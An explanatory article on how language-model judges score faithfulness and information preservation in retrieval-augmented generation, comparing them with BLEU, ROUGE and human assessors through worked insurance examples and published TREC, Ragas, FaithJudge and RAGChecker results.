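# Language-model judges for retrieval-augmented generation, and how their scores compare with BLEU and other baselines

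## What is being scored, and against what?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up passages in a collection of documents and a language model uses them to write an answer to a question. Organisations use it for material that the model's training did not cover, such as internal records, insurance policies or recent case law. The answers are free text and hard to grade, because two good answers to the same question may share almost no words. Evaluators now mostly use a second language model, called a judge, to grade them. *Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?* (Brehme, Ströhle and Breu, 2025) reviewed 63 papers on RAG evaluation and found judges in 41 of them. The older approach counts the words and phrases that an answer shares with one already accepted as correct. The best-known score of this kind is BLEU, which was introduced for machine translation in 2002.

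### The four texts

In *ragR*, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a typical RAG system they built for the R programming language. The system first cuts the documents into overlapping chunks (1,600 characters each in their experiments) and turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. When a user asks a question, the system embeds it the same way and puts the five nearest chunks into a prompt with the question. A language model then writes the answer.

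An evaluator has up to four texts to work with: the user's question, the context (the retrieved passages that the model received), the model's answer, and a reference answer that people accept as correct and complete. The first three are available whenever the system runs, but somebody has to write the reference answer.

The running example from here on is a question about how long an insurance policy covers water damage. The context is "The policy covers water damage for two years. Frost damage is excluded." The reference answer is "the policy covers water damage for two years". One system gives answer A, "the policy covers water damage for ten years", and another gives answer B, "flooding is insured for 24 months". The example treats flooding and water damage as the same thing, though an insurance lawyer might distinguish them. Answer A repeats seven of the reference answer's eight words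 but gets the duration wrong. Answer B is correct, although the only word it shares with the reference answer is "for".

### Faithfulness and information preservation

Faithfulness, also called groundedness or support, is the degree to which the context supports what the answer says. Answer B is faithful, since 24 months is two years. Answer A is not faithful, because nothing in the context supports its figure of ten.

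An answer can be faithful to the retrieved text and still be false. If the retriever had fetched an outdated version of the policy that did promise ten years, Answer A would be perfectly faithful but would still mislead the customer. For this reason, *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) replaces faithfulness with a correctness score on one of its benchmarks. Correctness compares the answer with the reference answer, regardless of what the system retrieved.

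Information preservation is how fully an answer keeps the information it should carry over from the context or the reference answer. It is also called completeness, coverage or recall. Answer B keeps both parts of the reference answer, what is covered and the period, while Answer A keeps what is covered but gets the period wrong.

So far the same answer has done best on both qualities, but an answer can easily have one without the other. The answer "frost damage is excluded" would be entirely faithful to the context but preserve nothing of the reference answer. If a system instead replied "the policy covers water damage for two years and fire damage for five", it would preserve the whole reference answer, but half of the reply would be invented.

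*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) measures precision, the share of an answer's claims that hold up, and recall, the share of the relevant facts that the answer states. A claim here is a short statement that a checker can verify on its own. The paper uses Formula 1 race data because fixed rules can list every fact that mattered to a decision, which is rarely possible with ordinary documents. A language model extracted the claims, and a program checked them against the data. In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest precision of the general-purpose models, 0.89, but stated only 46% of the relevant facts. Claude-sonnet-4-6 had a precision of 0.82 and stated 84%. With precision and recall weighted equally, claude-sonnet-4-6 ranked first and grok-4.3 last. This ranking did not hold in English, where grok-4.3 stated 84% of the facts and had the best combined score of the group.

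The split also appears when people do the scoring. In the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluation campaigns, trained assessors grade research groups' systems for the US standards institute, NIST. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports completeness and support separately. For completeness, the assessors work from nuggets, short facts that a good answer should contain, and count how many of the vital ones an answer fully states. For support, they check each sentence of the answer against the first passage it cites. One submission, "no-llm-refined", came first on support with 0.84 out of 1 and last of 20 on vital nuggets with 0.06. The leader on nuggets scored 0.39 there and 0.36 on support. The assessors graded support on 17 questions and nuggets on 22, too few for small gaps between systems to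 mean much, though the gaps here are large.

Unlike faithfulness, information preservation requires someone to decide what the answer should contain. Answer B is complete when judged against the reference answer, but both answers are incomplete when judged against the whole context because they omit the frost exclusion. The instructions may also leave this decision to the judge. *Play Favorites* (2025), for instance, has the judge rate whether the output contains the information and detail necessary to answer the input, on a scale from none of it to all of it.

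### Scores that need a reference answer and scores that do not

An evaluator can use a score only where the text it compares answers with is available. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), a study of answers about contracts, divides its baselines by whether they need a reference answer. BLEU, the related metric ROUGE, and BERTScore (which compares numerical representations of words instead of the words themselves) all need one. A faithfulness score needs only the contract from which the model drew its answer. A company can therefore compute faithfulness on live traffic, where nobody has written reference answers, but can compute BLEU only on a prepared test set.

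| Score | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The answer with the context |
| Support, as TREC measures it | Each answer sentence with a passage that it cites |
| Completeness or recall | The answer with the reference answer or a list of nuggets |
| BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR, BERTScore | The answer with the reference answer |
| Answer relevance | The answer with the question |
| Context recall | The context with the reference answer |

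The score in the last row evaluates the retriever by checking whether the retrieved passages contain what the reference answer says. It does not use the system's own answer.

A metric's name is a poor guide to what it measures. The judge prompt in *RAG-TESTER* (2026) defines faithfulness as whether the answer is grounded "compared to the correct answer". That is correctness in the terms used above, so the resulting score is not comparable with a faithfulness score computed from the context. TREC's support is narrower than faithfulness because a sentence that the context fully backs still counts as unsupported if the system cited no passage for it.

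### Correlation and agreement

Evaluators test whether these scores are useful by comparing them with other scores or with people's ratings, and they summarize each comparison as a coefficient. For example, a person might rate five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while a judge gives the same answers 10, 20, 40, 30 and 100 points.

Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. It runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line), and here it is 0.85. Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks. The judge's ranks are 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5, so ρ is 0.90. Kendall's τ is the share of answer pairs that the two raters put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Five answers make ten pairs, and the raters agree on the order of nine, so τ is 0.80.

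All three values come from the same ten numbers, so a τ of 0.80 in one paper is not a worse result than a ρ of 0.90 in another. If the judge had given the last answer 50 points instead of 100, r would rise to 0.90, but ρ and τ would stay the same because they depend only on the order of the scores.

Adding 20 points to all of a judge's scores would leave all three coefficients unchanged, so they can't show whether a judge is lenient. Upadhyay and colleagues found such leniency at TREC 2025, where GPT-OSS 120B gave most systems higher support scores than the human assessors did (0.95 against 0.84 for the top system) but ranked them in a similar order.

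Where raters assign labels such as "supported" and "not supported", the natural measure is the share of items on which they match. Two raters who labelled at random would match on some items too, and chance-corrected coefficients allow for that. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of matches and p_e the share to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The correction can be large. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, had NIST assessors and GPT-4o label 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage as fully, partly or not supported. The labels matched in 56% of cases. The label counts in the paper imply that chance alone would produce about 34%, which puts kappa near 0.33.

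Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement corrected for chance, and it works for any number of raters, even if some skipped items. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can give small differences on a rating scale less weight than large ones.

A common rule of thumb, which *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) repeats, is that a kappa above 0.6 shows substantial agreement and one below 0.4 suggests ambiguous instructions. The rule works badly when nearly all items deserve the same label. In one experiment by Rehman and colleagues, two annotators and a gpt-4o-mini judge checked 175 statements for faithfulness. The judge matched the annotators on 93% of the statements, but kappa was −0.01. Almost every statement was supported, so kappa depended on the few that were not, and the judge and the annotators seldom agreed on which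 those were.

Lopsided data alone does not explain such a low kappa, because the two annotators rated the same data and reached a kappa of 0.62 with each other. Rehman and colleagues lean towards that explanation, noting that an alternative coefficient, Gwet's AC1, stays at 0.93. On this material the judge was usually right but close to useless for finding unsupported statements, which is the main purpose of a faithfulness score.

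### People as the yardstick

Human ratings are the usual standard for checking automatic scores. Whether a passage supports a sentence depends on meaning, which no instrument can measure independently of a reader, and automatic scores exist to save the cost of human readers. Yet Brehme and colleagues found only six studies that compared language-model judges with people, all of which reported a positive correlation.

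Human assessors also make mistakes. When Thakur and colleagues reviewed cases where the assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed, they found that some assessors had missed a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others had marked a sentence as supported when the passage did not contain the information, perhaps because they knew it to be true. An independent person relabelled 537 of the disputed pairs. On those from the main condition, where assessors had not seen GPT-4o's labels, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. This is evidence that the assessors made errors, but it does not show that GPT-4o is the better judge overall, because the sample left out every pair on which the two had agreed, and both may have been wrong on some of those.

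Even careful experts can also disagree. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, a benchmark for German law, cite an experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginner-level law exams. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18. Agreement depends a good deal on what people are judging. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), annotators reached an alpha of 0.76 on whether a passage supported a statement, but only 0.51 on whether statements were factually correct, which clinicians judge using their own knowledge and experience. Checking one text against another is easier. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two annotators' scores for the faithfulness of 50 answers correlated at r = 0.96.

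In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three annotators rated faithfulness from 1 to 5, with an average rating of 4.78 and an alpha of 0.01. The paper attributes the low alpha to the crowding of ratings at the top of the scale, and argues that even perfectly consistent annotators would score near 0. That is incorrect, because annotators who gave identical ratings would get an alpha of 1, provided the ratings varied at all. Crowding explains why a few lower ratings determine alpha, but not why the three annotators gave those ratings to different answers.

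### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

An evaluator with judge scores, BLEU scores and human ratings can compute three correlations. The correlation of each automatic score with the human ratings shows how well that score can stand in for human raters. The correlation between judge scores and BLEU shows only whether the two move together, not which to trust when they disagree.

The insurance example shows why a low correlation between a judge's scores and BLEU doesn't necessarily count against the judge. A word-overlap score puts answer A far above answer B, but a competent judge of faithfulness would prefer B, and so would a customer.

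*Efficient LLM Distillation for Bangladesh Legal Context* (2026) makes this mistake. The study had Gemma-3 27B rate the faithfulness of 50 answers from 1 to 5. The model gave a 1 to 15 answers that scored above 0.50 on ROUGE-L, another word-overlap metric. The study treats this as a contradiction and concludes that the judge failed to track the quality of the text overlap. But a faithfulness judge isn't meant to track overlap, and a perfect judge would produce the same pattern on answer A. The judge may still have been poor. It gave 35 of the 50 answers the lowest grade, which is suspicious, but it would take human ratings to tell whether those grades were wrong.

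Nagl and colleagues ask how well automatic metrics such as BLEU correlate with "rubric-based legal evaluation". GPT-5.4-mini does this evaluation by applying a grading rubric, so the result compares BLEU with a language-model judge, though the wording could suggest human graders. They compare the judge with human graders separately, and report r = 0.76 and a kappa of 0.60.

How well a judge and BLEU each correlate with human ratings does not determine how well they correlate with each other. *KoBLEX* (2025), a benchmark of legal questions that require multi-step reasoning, reports r = 0.85 between its own judge-based score and human ratings, and r = 0.52 between BLEU and human ratings. Given those figures, the correlation between the judge-based score and BLEU could be anywhere from about −0.01 to 0.89. An older faithfulness score had a correlation of 0.07 with the same human ratings, far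 below BLEU, so using a judge does not guarantee closer agreement with people than word overlap gives.

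## How does a language model score faithfulness?

The simplest way to get a faithfulness score from a language model is to show it the context and the answer and ask for a number. Other procedures have the model check one claim at a time or compare each sentence with the passage it cites. An evaluator can also ask for a single overall score but include human-labeled examples in the prompt. The procedure determines what a score of 0.5 means and which errors the judge is likely to miss.

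### One rating for the whole answer

Fu, Laskar and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Judges?*, used a typical prompt for direct rating. The model has to rate the faithfulness of a news summary from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) without explanation, and the prompt includes one worked example, a faithful summary rated 5. The prompt doesn't explain what separates a 2 from a 4. Answer A in the insurance example, "the policy covers water damage for ten years", could reasonably get a 1 because the one figure the customer asked about is wrong, or a 3 because the policy does cover water damage.

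The prompt in *Play Favorites* removes some of this vagueness. It labels five levels, from "none is faithful" through "approximately half is faithful" to "all is faithful", and the judge must explain its reasoning before it picks one. But a response counts as unfaithful only if it clearly contradicts the context, or if the task implies that it must be based on the context and it isn't. A RAG task should imply this, but the judge has to infer it from the task description. If the judge doesn't, the invented claim that the policy covers fire damage for five years could pass, because the context doesn't mention fire and so doesn't contradict the claim.

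Early results for direct rating were poor. Fu and colleagues tested it on FRANK, a collection of 2,250 human judgments of errors in summaries by nine systems, most of them much weaker at writing than current models. GPT-4's ratings of a summary's overall factuality had a Pearson correlation of 0.09 with the human judgments, compared with 0.02 for GPT-3.5 and −0.09 for Google's PaLM-2.

These are partial correlations, which remove the part of an association that comes from differences between systems and datasets. Without this correction, a judge's scores could correlate with human ratings across the whole pool just because it recognised the style of a more faithful system, even if it couldn't tell a faithful summary from an unfaithful one by the same system. After the correction, almost no correlation remained. GPT-4's 0.09 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0003), but it is far too small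 to be useful. Older factuality metrics had not passed 0.3 on the same benchmark either, so part of the difficulty may lie in the data.

Fu and colleagues also tried an indirect method. The model writes a question and a short answer from the summary, then answers the same question from the source article. The score is the word overlap between the two short answers. The correlations were again close to zero, and the insurance example suggests one reason. When the question is how long the cover lasts, answer A gives "ten years" and the context gives "two years". Half of the words match, so answer A scores 0.5. Answer B gives "24 months", which is correct but scores 0 because it shares no word with "two years".

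Everything above concerns models from mid-2023. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) looked at a wider set of studies on summarization, question answering and translation, and found that language-model judges were commonly the metric that correlated best with human judgments.

### Claim by claim

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, proposed a procedure with two prompts. The first gives the model the question and the answer, and asks it to turn each sentence of the answer into one or more statements. The question has to be there because an answer such as "24 months" asserts nothing by itself. The second prompt gives the model the context and the list of statements. For each statement, the model writes a brief explanation and then a verdict, yes or no, on whether the context supports it. The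 faithfulness score is

F = |V| / |S|,

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| the number that the model found supported.

With the context "The policy covers water damage for two years. Frost damage is excluded", the procedure should run as follows.

| Answer | Statements | Verdict | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "the policy covers water damage for ten years" | The policy covers water damage for ten years. | No | 0/1 = 0 |
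| B: "flooding is insured for 24 months" | Flooding is insured for 24 months. | Yes | 1/1 = 1 |
| "the policy covers water damage for two years and fire damage for five" | The policy covers water damage for two years. The policy covers fire damage for five years. | Yes, no | 1/2 = 0.5 |

The score in the first row depends on how the model splits the answer into statements. The prompt also allows two statements, "the policy covers water damage" and "the cover lasts ten years". The context supports only the first, so answer A would then score 0.5 instead of 0.

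A bad split can also change the meaning. A faithful answer might read "the policy does not cover water damage after two years". If the model drops the last three words while extracting the statement, what remains contradicts the context, and the answer loses credit. If the model overlooks a claim, the claim goes unchecked. In the last row of the table, a model that missed the part about fire would return a perfect score. Malin and colleagues describe the same weakness in older methods that extract facts as subject-predicate-object triples, where the extraction can be incomplete or inaccurate, particularly when the information is complex.

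Even when the answer is split into statements perfectly, the formula gives every statement the same weight. Adding "frost damage is excluded" to answer A would raise its score from 0 to 0.5, though the customer would still believe in ten years of cover. A reply such as "I could not find this in the documents" may contain no statements about the policy, which makes the score 0/0, and the evaluator has to decide how to count it. The score also doesn't account for omissions, which later tools such as RAGChecker address by extracting claims from the reference answer too.

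To validate the procedure, Es and colleagues built a small dataset called WikiEval from 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, after the model's reported training cutoff. ChatGPT wrote a question about the opening section of each page and answered it twice, once with that section in the prompt and once without. Two annotators picked the more faithful answer and agreed in about 95% of cases. With gpt-3.5-turbo-16k as the judge, the claim procedure matched the annotators' choice 95% of the time. Asking ChatGPT to rate each answer from 0 to 10 matched it 72% of the time, with ties broken at random. Asking ChatGPT which of the two answers was better matched it 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

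This test was easy because one answer came from a model that was given the relevant text, and the other came from a model without it, answering about events that were probably not in its training data. Developers usually need to find one invented detail in an otherwise sound answer, which is much harder. The sample is also small, so the 23-point lead over the direct rating amounts to about a dozen questions.

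A larger comparison is less favourable to splitting. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested judges on four sets of summaries that people had checked for hallucinations, meaning content that the source contradicts or does not support. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that the judge catches and the share of sound ones that it lets through. Guessing gives 50%. In one condition, Llama-3.3 70B split the summaries into claims and the judge checked the claims with the Ragas prompt. In the other, the judge read each summary whole, with one of two prompts from earlier work.

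| Judge | Claim by claim | Whole summary, two prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 76.6%, 77.4% |
| o3-mini-high | 72.1% | 75.0%, 76.2% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 72.3% | 74.4%, 73.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 70.8% | 67.4%, 75.3% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 65.4% | 60.9%, 65.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 67.8% | 58.6%, 58.2% |

Splitting raised the small Llama model's score by about nine points and lowered GPT-4o's by about four. This may be because a weak judge benefits from short, simple questions, while a stronger one can handle the whole text and judges claims less well out of context. But the wording of the prompts changed along with the splitting, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the split. It does show that the large lead on WikiEval doesn't predict how newer judges perform on harder material.

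### Verdicts from the judge's own knowledge

Whether a judge rates a whole answer or checks its claims, it has to compare two texts without relying on anything else it has learned, and models don't always do this. If a judge's training data suggested that household policies never cover flooding, it might reject answer B even though the context supports it. Conversely, an answer might add that burst pipes are a common cause of water damage, which is true but absent from the context. A judge may mark this claim as supported because it matches what the model learned in training.

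The most direct evidence comes from a related task, in which the judge compares an answer with a reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges graded less accurately when the reference was swapped for one that conflicted with what they had learned in training. When the new reference matched the judge's own knowledge, the loss nearly disappeared. So the judges could follow the instructions, and the conflict caused the loss. Checking an answer against retrieved passages involves much the same comparison, so there is little reason to expect it to avoid this problem.

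*Task Matters* (2025) describes the same tendency in GPT-4o, based on a reading of cases where the model and human annotators gave different grades. It warns that the tendency may persist in stronger models, citing GPT-5.2, which had the steepest decline in the paper's tests of conflict between context and memory. That evidence is indirect, because the decline occurred on tasks that require the model's own knowledge rather than on grading one text against another.

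### Sentence by sentence, against the citation

Many RAG systems attach citations to their sentences, which narrows the judge's task to deciding whether the cited passage supports the sentence. Thakur and colleagues had both GPT-4o and NIST's trained assessors judge this for 45 submissions on 36 topics at TREC 2024. The topics were Bing search queries that call for long answers, such as how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships.

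GPT-4o received one sentence and one cited passage at a time, and returned one of three labels without explanation. "Full support" means the passage backs all the information in the sentence, "partial support" means it backs some, and "no support" means it backs none. A system could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, far more than the assessors had time to read, so both they and GPT-4o judged only the first one.

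The labels become numbers, s = 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none, and the numbers become two scores for each answer:

weighted precision = (sum of s over the judged citations) / (number of judged citations)

weighted recall = (sum of s over the judged citations) / (number of sentences in the answer)

Suppose an answer about the insurance policy has three sentences. The first, "water and fire damage are covered for two years", cites the policy text, which partly supports it, so it scores 0.5. The second, "frost damage is excluded", cites the same text, which fully supports it, so it scores 1. The third, "claims must arrive within a month", cites nothing. Precision is the average over the two sentences with citations, (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, and recall is the average over all three, (0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5. Because only the first citation in each sentence counts, precision and recall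 differ only when some sentences have no citations. This happened often. For example, a baseline built on GPT-4o had a precision of 0.65 but a recall of 0.40 in the assessors' scores.

The procedure needs no claim extraction, but it is coarse. A long sentence with five correct facts and one wrong date gets the same 0.5 as a sentence that is mostly invented. If a sentence combines facts from two passages, it can get only partial support from the first passage alone, even if the two passages together support all of it.

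#### How GPT-4o compared with the assessors

On 22 topics, the assessors labelled every pair from scratch, and GPT-4o agreed with them on 56% of pairs, with a kappa of about 0.33. On the other 14 topics, the assessors could see GPT-4o's label as they labelled 4,165 pairs. Agreement on those pairs was 72%, and the label counts imply a kappa of about 0.57.

The higher figure is weak evidence that GPT-4o was right more often, because people tend to keep a proposed label unless it is plainly wrong, and the topics also differed between the conditions. The assessors still overruled the label they were shown more than a quarter of the time, which is perhaps more telling.

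| Who labelled | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors, from scratch | 40.8% | 24.5% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o, same pairs | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% |
| Assessors who saw GPT-4o's labels | 43.5% | 25.8% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4o, same pairs | 49.1% | 31.9% | 19.0% |

GPT-4o was clearly more lenient than the assessors, especially on unsupported pairs, where a faithfulness check matters most. Of the pairs that the assessors, working from scratch, marked as unsupported, GPT-4o gave the same label to only about 40%. It labeled another 44% partly supported and 17% fully supported. GPT-4o's own "no support" labels were more dependable, as the assessors agreed with about three in four of them.

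Yet the two ranked the submissions similarly, with a Kendall's τ between system-level scores above 0.79 for precision and recall in both conditions. Averaging over hundreds of sentences evens out many individual errors, and equal leniency toward all submissions does not change τ. The scores scattered much more widely for single topics. A high system-level τ therefore supports using GPT-4o to compare submissions across many topics, but not to decide whether a particular sentence is safe to show a user.

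One odd entry probably lowered the correlation. Assessors working from scratch gave the submission "webis-manual" a precision of 0.08, the lowest of 45, while GPT-4o gave it 0.70, which ranked 19th. Its answers average 1.7 sentences in the assessors' results and 14.1 in GPT-4o's, so the assessors and GPT-4o apparently did not grade the same text.

#### The disputed pairs

Thakur and colleagues gave an independent person 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed, about 15 from each topic and drawn from both conditions. Where the assessors had labeled from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the pairs and with the assessor on 31%. Where the assessors had seen GPT-4o's labels, the gap was smaller, at 52% and 37%. The person's kappa with GPT-4o was 0.29 in the from-scratch condition and 0.27 in the other, and their kappa with the assessors was −0.03 and 0.07.

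All four kappas are very low, but the sample made low values almost unavoidable. It contained only pairs that GPT-4o and the assessor had labelled differently, so the independent person could agree with at most one of them on each pair. If GPT-4o and the assessor had been equally good, and the independent person had always agreed with one or the other, each would have matched the independent person on 50% of the pairs. Chance agreement with three labels was about a third here, so kappa would have been only about 0.25 for both. The sample excluded the pairs that everyone would have labelled alike, which raise kappa in an ordinary sample.

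Having the independent person label only disagreements also exaggerates GPT-4o's advantage. If that person had also labelled the 56% of pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessors agreed, and had confirmed every label, they would have matched GPT-4o on about 78% of all pairs and the assessors on about 70%. GPT-4o's lead would then have been about nine points instead of twenty.

A second language model, Llama-3.1 405B, labelled the disputed pairs with the same prompt and agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the assessors (kappa 0.60 against −0.20 in the from-scratch condition). This is poor evidence that GPT-4o was right, because both models put about half of the disputed pairs in the middle category, partial support. The assessors had labelled 47% of the pairs unsupported, while the independent person labelled 50% fully supported. Some of the disagreement is therefore about where one label ends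 and the next begins, and one more person's labels can't establish the correct boundary.

GPT-4o also made plain mistakes. It confused terms with related meanings, such as police and security specialists. It sometimes overlooked information at the end of a sentence and too readily rated the sentence as fully supported. It rated sentences as partially supported when they shared only a theme with the passage.

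#### TREC 2025

The next year's campaign repeated the comparison with a newer judge, the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B, and longer requests of several sentences each. Upadhyay and colleagues compared the model's labels with those of NIST assessors on 17 requests and describe the system-level τ as high. For weighted recall, τ is about 0.84 when calculated from the scores they list for the 55 submissions in both sets of results, which is similar to the year before.

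The newer judge gave all 55 submissions a higher recall than the assessors did, but the difference varied widely. "nugget-generation" gained 0.04, while "lg_nt_q4d12l3_c" went from 0.48 to 0.79 and climbed from 17th place to 6th. Some of this variation may be noise from the small number of requests. Still, the judge's uneven leniency alone could produce a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 between two systems, so a developer who uses it to compare systems should be wary of gaps that size.

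### Annotated examples in the prompt

In the procedures described so far, the judge applies a general definition of support to a text it sees for the first time. FaithJudge, a method from Tamber and colleagues, also shows the judge how people applied the definition to the same source. The prompt includes other models' summaries of an article, in which people have marked the faulty passages, referred to the relevant part of the source and noted how serious each fault is. The judge then grades a new summary of that article.

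In the insurance example, the prompt would contain answer A with "ten years" marked as an error and a pointer to the "two years" in the policy. Given that note, a judge should easily catch the same error in a new answer that says "a decade of cover".

The main test used *FaithBench*, a deliberately hard collection. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) chose news and encyclopedia articles whose summaries automatic detectors disagreed about most often. The version that Tamber and colleagues used has 75 articles, each summarized by ten language models. Annotators labelled a fault "unwanted" if the article contradicted or didn't support the content, "benign" if the content was missing from the article but world knowledge supported it, and "questionable" if the case was unclear. The remark about burst pipes would probably count as benign. The annotators didn't always agree, and agreement was low on benign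 and questionable cases.

To score each summary, FaithJudge gave the judge model the other nine with their annotations. With o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025 run at high effort, it reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. It flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted content and passed 176 of the 203 clean ones. Without the examples, the same model reached at most 68.8%. The examples also raised GPT-4o's balanced accuracy from at most 65.9% to 79.5%. A majority vote among several judges did no better than o3-mini-high alone.

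That headline figure excludes the 151 summaries with only benign or questionable faults. A judge is most likely to rely on its prior knowledge in these cases, and FaithJudge did poorly on them, passing 50 of the 84 benign summaries as clean. A separate test used the part of FaithBench that supports a public leaderboard, and counted benign and questionable content as hallucination. FaithJudge's accuracy on that test was 77.6%, compared with 65.2% without examples.

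FaithJudge still missed almost one in five summaries with unwanted content. Adding more examples to the prompt made it catch more of them but also raised slightly more false alarms. It ranked models clearly better than the specialised detector behind the older leaderboard of Vectara, where several of the researchers work. When all kinds of fault counted, FaithJudge ordered six of the 45 possible pairs of models differently from the human annotations, while the older detector ordered 16 differently. If there were no ties, that corresponds to a τ of about 0.73 against 0.29, based on only ten models.

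The test closest to ordinary RAG use is on RAGTruth, a dataset that includes answers written from retrieved passages. The examples raised o3-mini-high's balanced accuracy there from 81.6% to 85.4%. The gain is understandably smaller, since nobody had selected these answers to be difficult and the judge had less room to improve.

Part of FaithJudge's advantage may come from recurring errors. If several models misread the same sentence of an article, the judge can recognise the mistake from an annotated example, which is easier than discovering it. This is legitimate in a benchmark whose articles stay fixed. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) takes this approach for a TREC task in which systems suggest questions that a reader should ask about a news article. Its judge sees the article, a question from the assessors' rubric and 40 questions from baseline systems,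 with labels for how closely each matches the rubric question. The paper leaves those baselines out of the validation and reports rank correlations comparable to the τ of around 0.8 at TREC 2024. The judge can then score new systems on the same test without new assessors.

Customers using a live system ask questions that nobody has annotated, about passages that nobody has checked, so the company has no marked answers to put in the judge's prompt unless it keeps paying people to mark them. An evaluator can show the judge marked answers to other questions instead, but the gains that Tamber and colleagues measured came from examples about the same source.

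## How does a language model score information preservation?

A judge can't identify missing information from the answer alone, so scoring information preservation requires a list of what the answer should have kept. Methods differ mainly in where that list comes from. Some take it from a reference answer and others from documents relevant to the question, while in a holistic rating the judge determines what should have been kept.

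From here on, the insurance example uses a fuller reference answer: "The policy covers water damage for two years. Frost damage is excluded." Answer B, "flooding is insured for 24 months", now omits the frost exclusion. Answer A also omits it, and still gives the coverage period as ten years instead of two.

### Claims from a reference answer

Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGCHECKER*, describe a tool that extracts claims from both the system's answer and the reference answer, then checks each set of claims against the other text. In their experiments, Llama 3 70B did both jobs. The main scores are

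precision = (answer claims that the reference answer supports) / (all answer claims)

recall = (reference claims that the answer supports) / (all reference claims)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Answer B makes one claim and it is correct, so its precision is 1. It states one of the two reference claims, so its recall is 0.5. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.67. Precision here measures correctness, not faithfulness, because the answer is compared with the reference answer.

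Low recall has two possible causes. Either the retriever never found the information, or the model that wrote the answer left it out. RAGChecker tells them apart with two more scores:

claim recall = (reference claims that the context supports) / (all reference claims)

context utilization = (reference claims that both the context and the answer support) / (reference claims that the context supports)

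If the retriever returned the whole policy text, answer B has a claim recall of 1 and a context utilization of 0.5, so the writing model caused the loss. If the retriever returned only the sentence on water damage, claim recall is 0.5 and context utilization is 1, so the retriever caused it. Overall recall is 0.5 in both cases. For any single answer, overall recall equals claim recall times context utilization, plus the share of reference claims that appear in the answer but not in the context.

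Ru and colleagues applied the scores to eight RAG systems and 4,162 questions from ten fields. Replacing BM25, a keyword-based retriever, with the neural retriever E5-Mistral raised claim recall from 74.0% to 83.5%, but context utilization hardly changed. With E5-Mistral, it was between 55% and 60% for all four writing models, so they left out at least 40% of the relevant claims they were given. GPT-4 had the highest recall, 53.0%.

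These figures depend on the quality of the reference answers. In most of the ten fields, the references were short human answers that GPT-4 had expanded into full ones. GPT-4 was also one of the models under test, so the references may favour the content it tends to include in a full answer. The scores agreed with human preferences to some extent, with a correlation of r = 0.61 for completeness.

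#### Weighting claims and penalising contradictions

Plain recall gives the frost exclusion as much weight as the period that the customer asked about. It also treats a wrong period and a missing one alike, since neither supports the reference claim. The scoring rule of LiveRAG, a 2025 competition for RAG systems, handles both problems. As Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025) explain in *SIGIR 2025 – LiveRAG Challenge Report*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted claims from the reference answer and labelled each one direct, useful or useless for the question. It then decided whether the system's answer implied each direct or useful claim (+1), contradicted it (−1) or did neither (0). The score is

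coverage = 0.7 × (average over direct claims) + 0.3 × (average over useful claims).

Suppose the judge labels the claim about water damage "direct" and the frost exclusion "useful". Answer B then scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Answer A contradicts the direct claim and scores −0.7. A reply that mentioned neither point would score 0. This ranking makes sense because a wrong period is worse for a customer than no period.

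LiveRAG's final correctness score combined coverage with relatedness, which compares the number of direct claims in the answer with the number of useless ones, so padding lowers the score. To check the judge, annotators graded the 13 leading teams' answers to 105 questions. The teams' correctness scores correlated with the annotators' coverage grades at r = 0.82, which is encouraging, but with only 13 teams the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.95.

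#### One rating instead of a list

*CCRS* (Muhamed, 2025) proposes a much simpler procedure. Llama 3 70B receives the answer, the reference answer and the context, and rates from 0 to 100 how much of the essential information the answer captures. The judge doesn't list what it counts as essential. It could give answer B a 50 because one of two facts is missing, or a 90 because the customer asked only about water damage.

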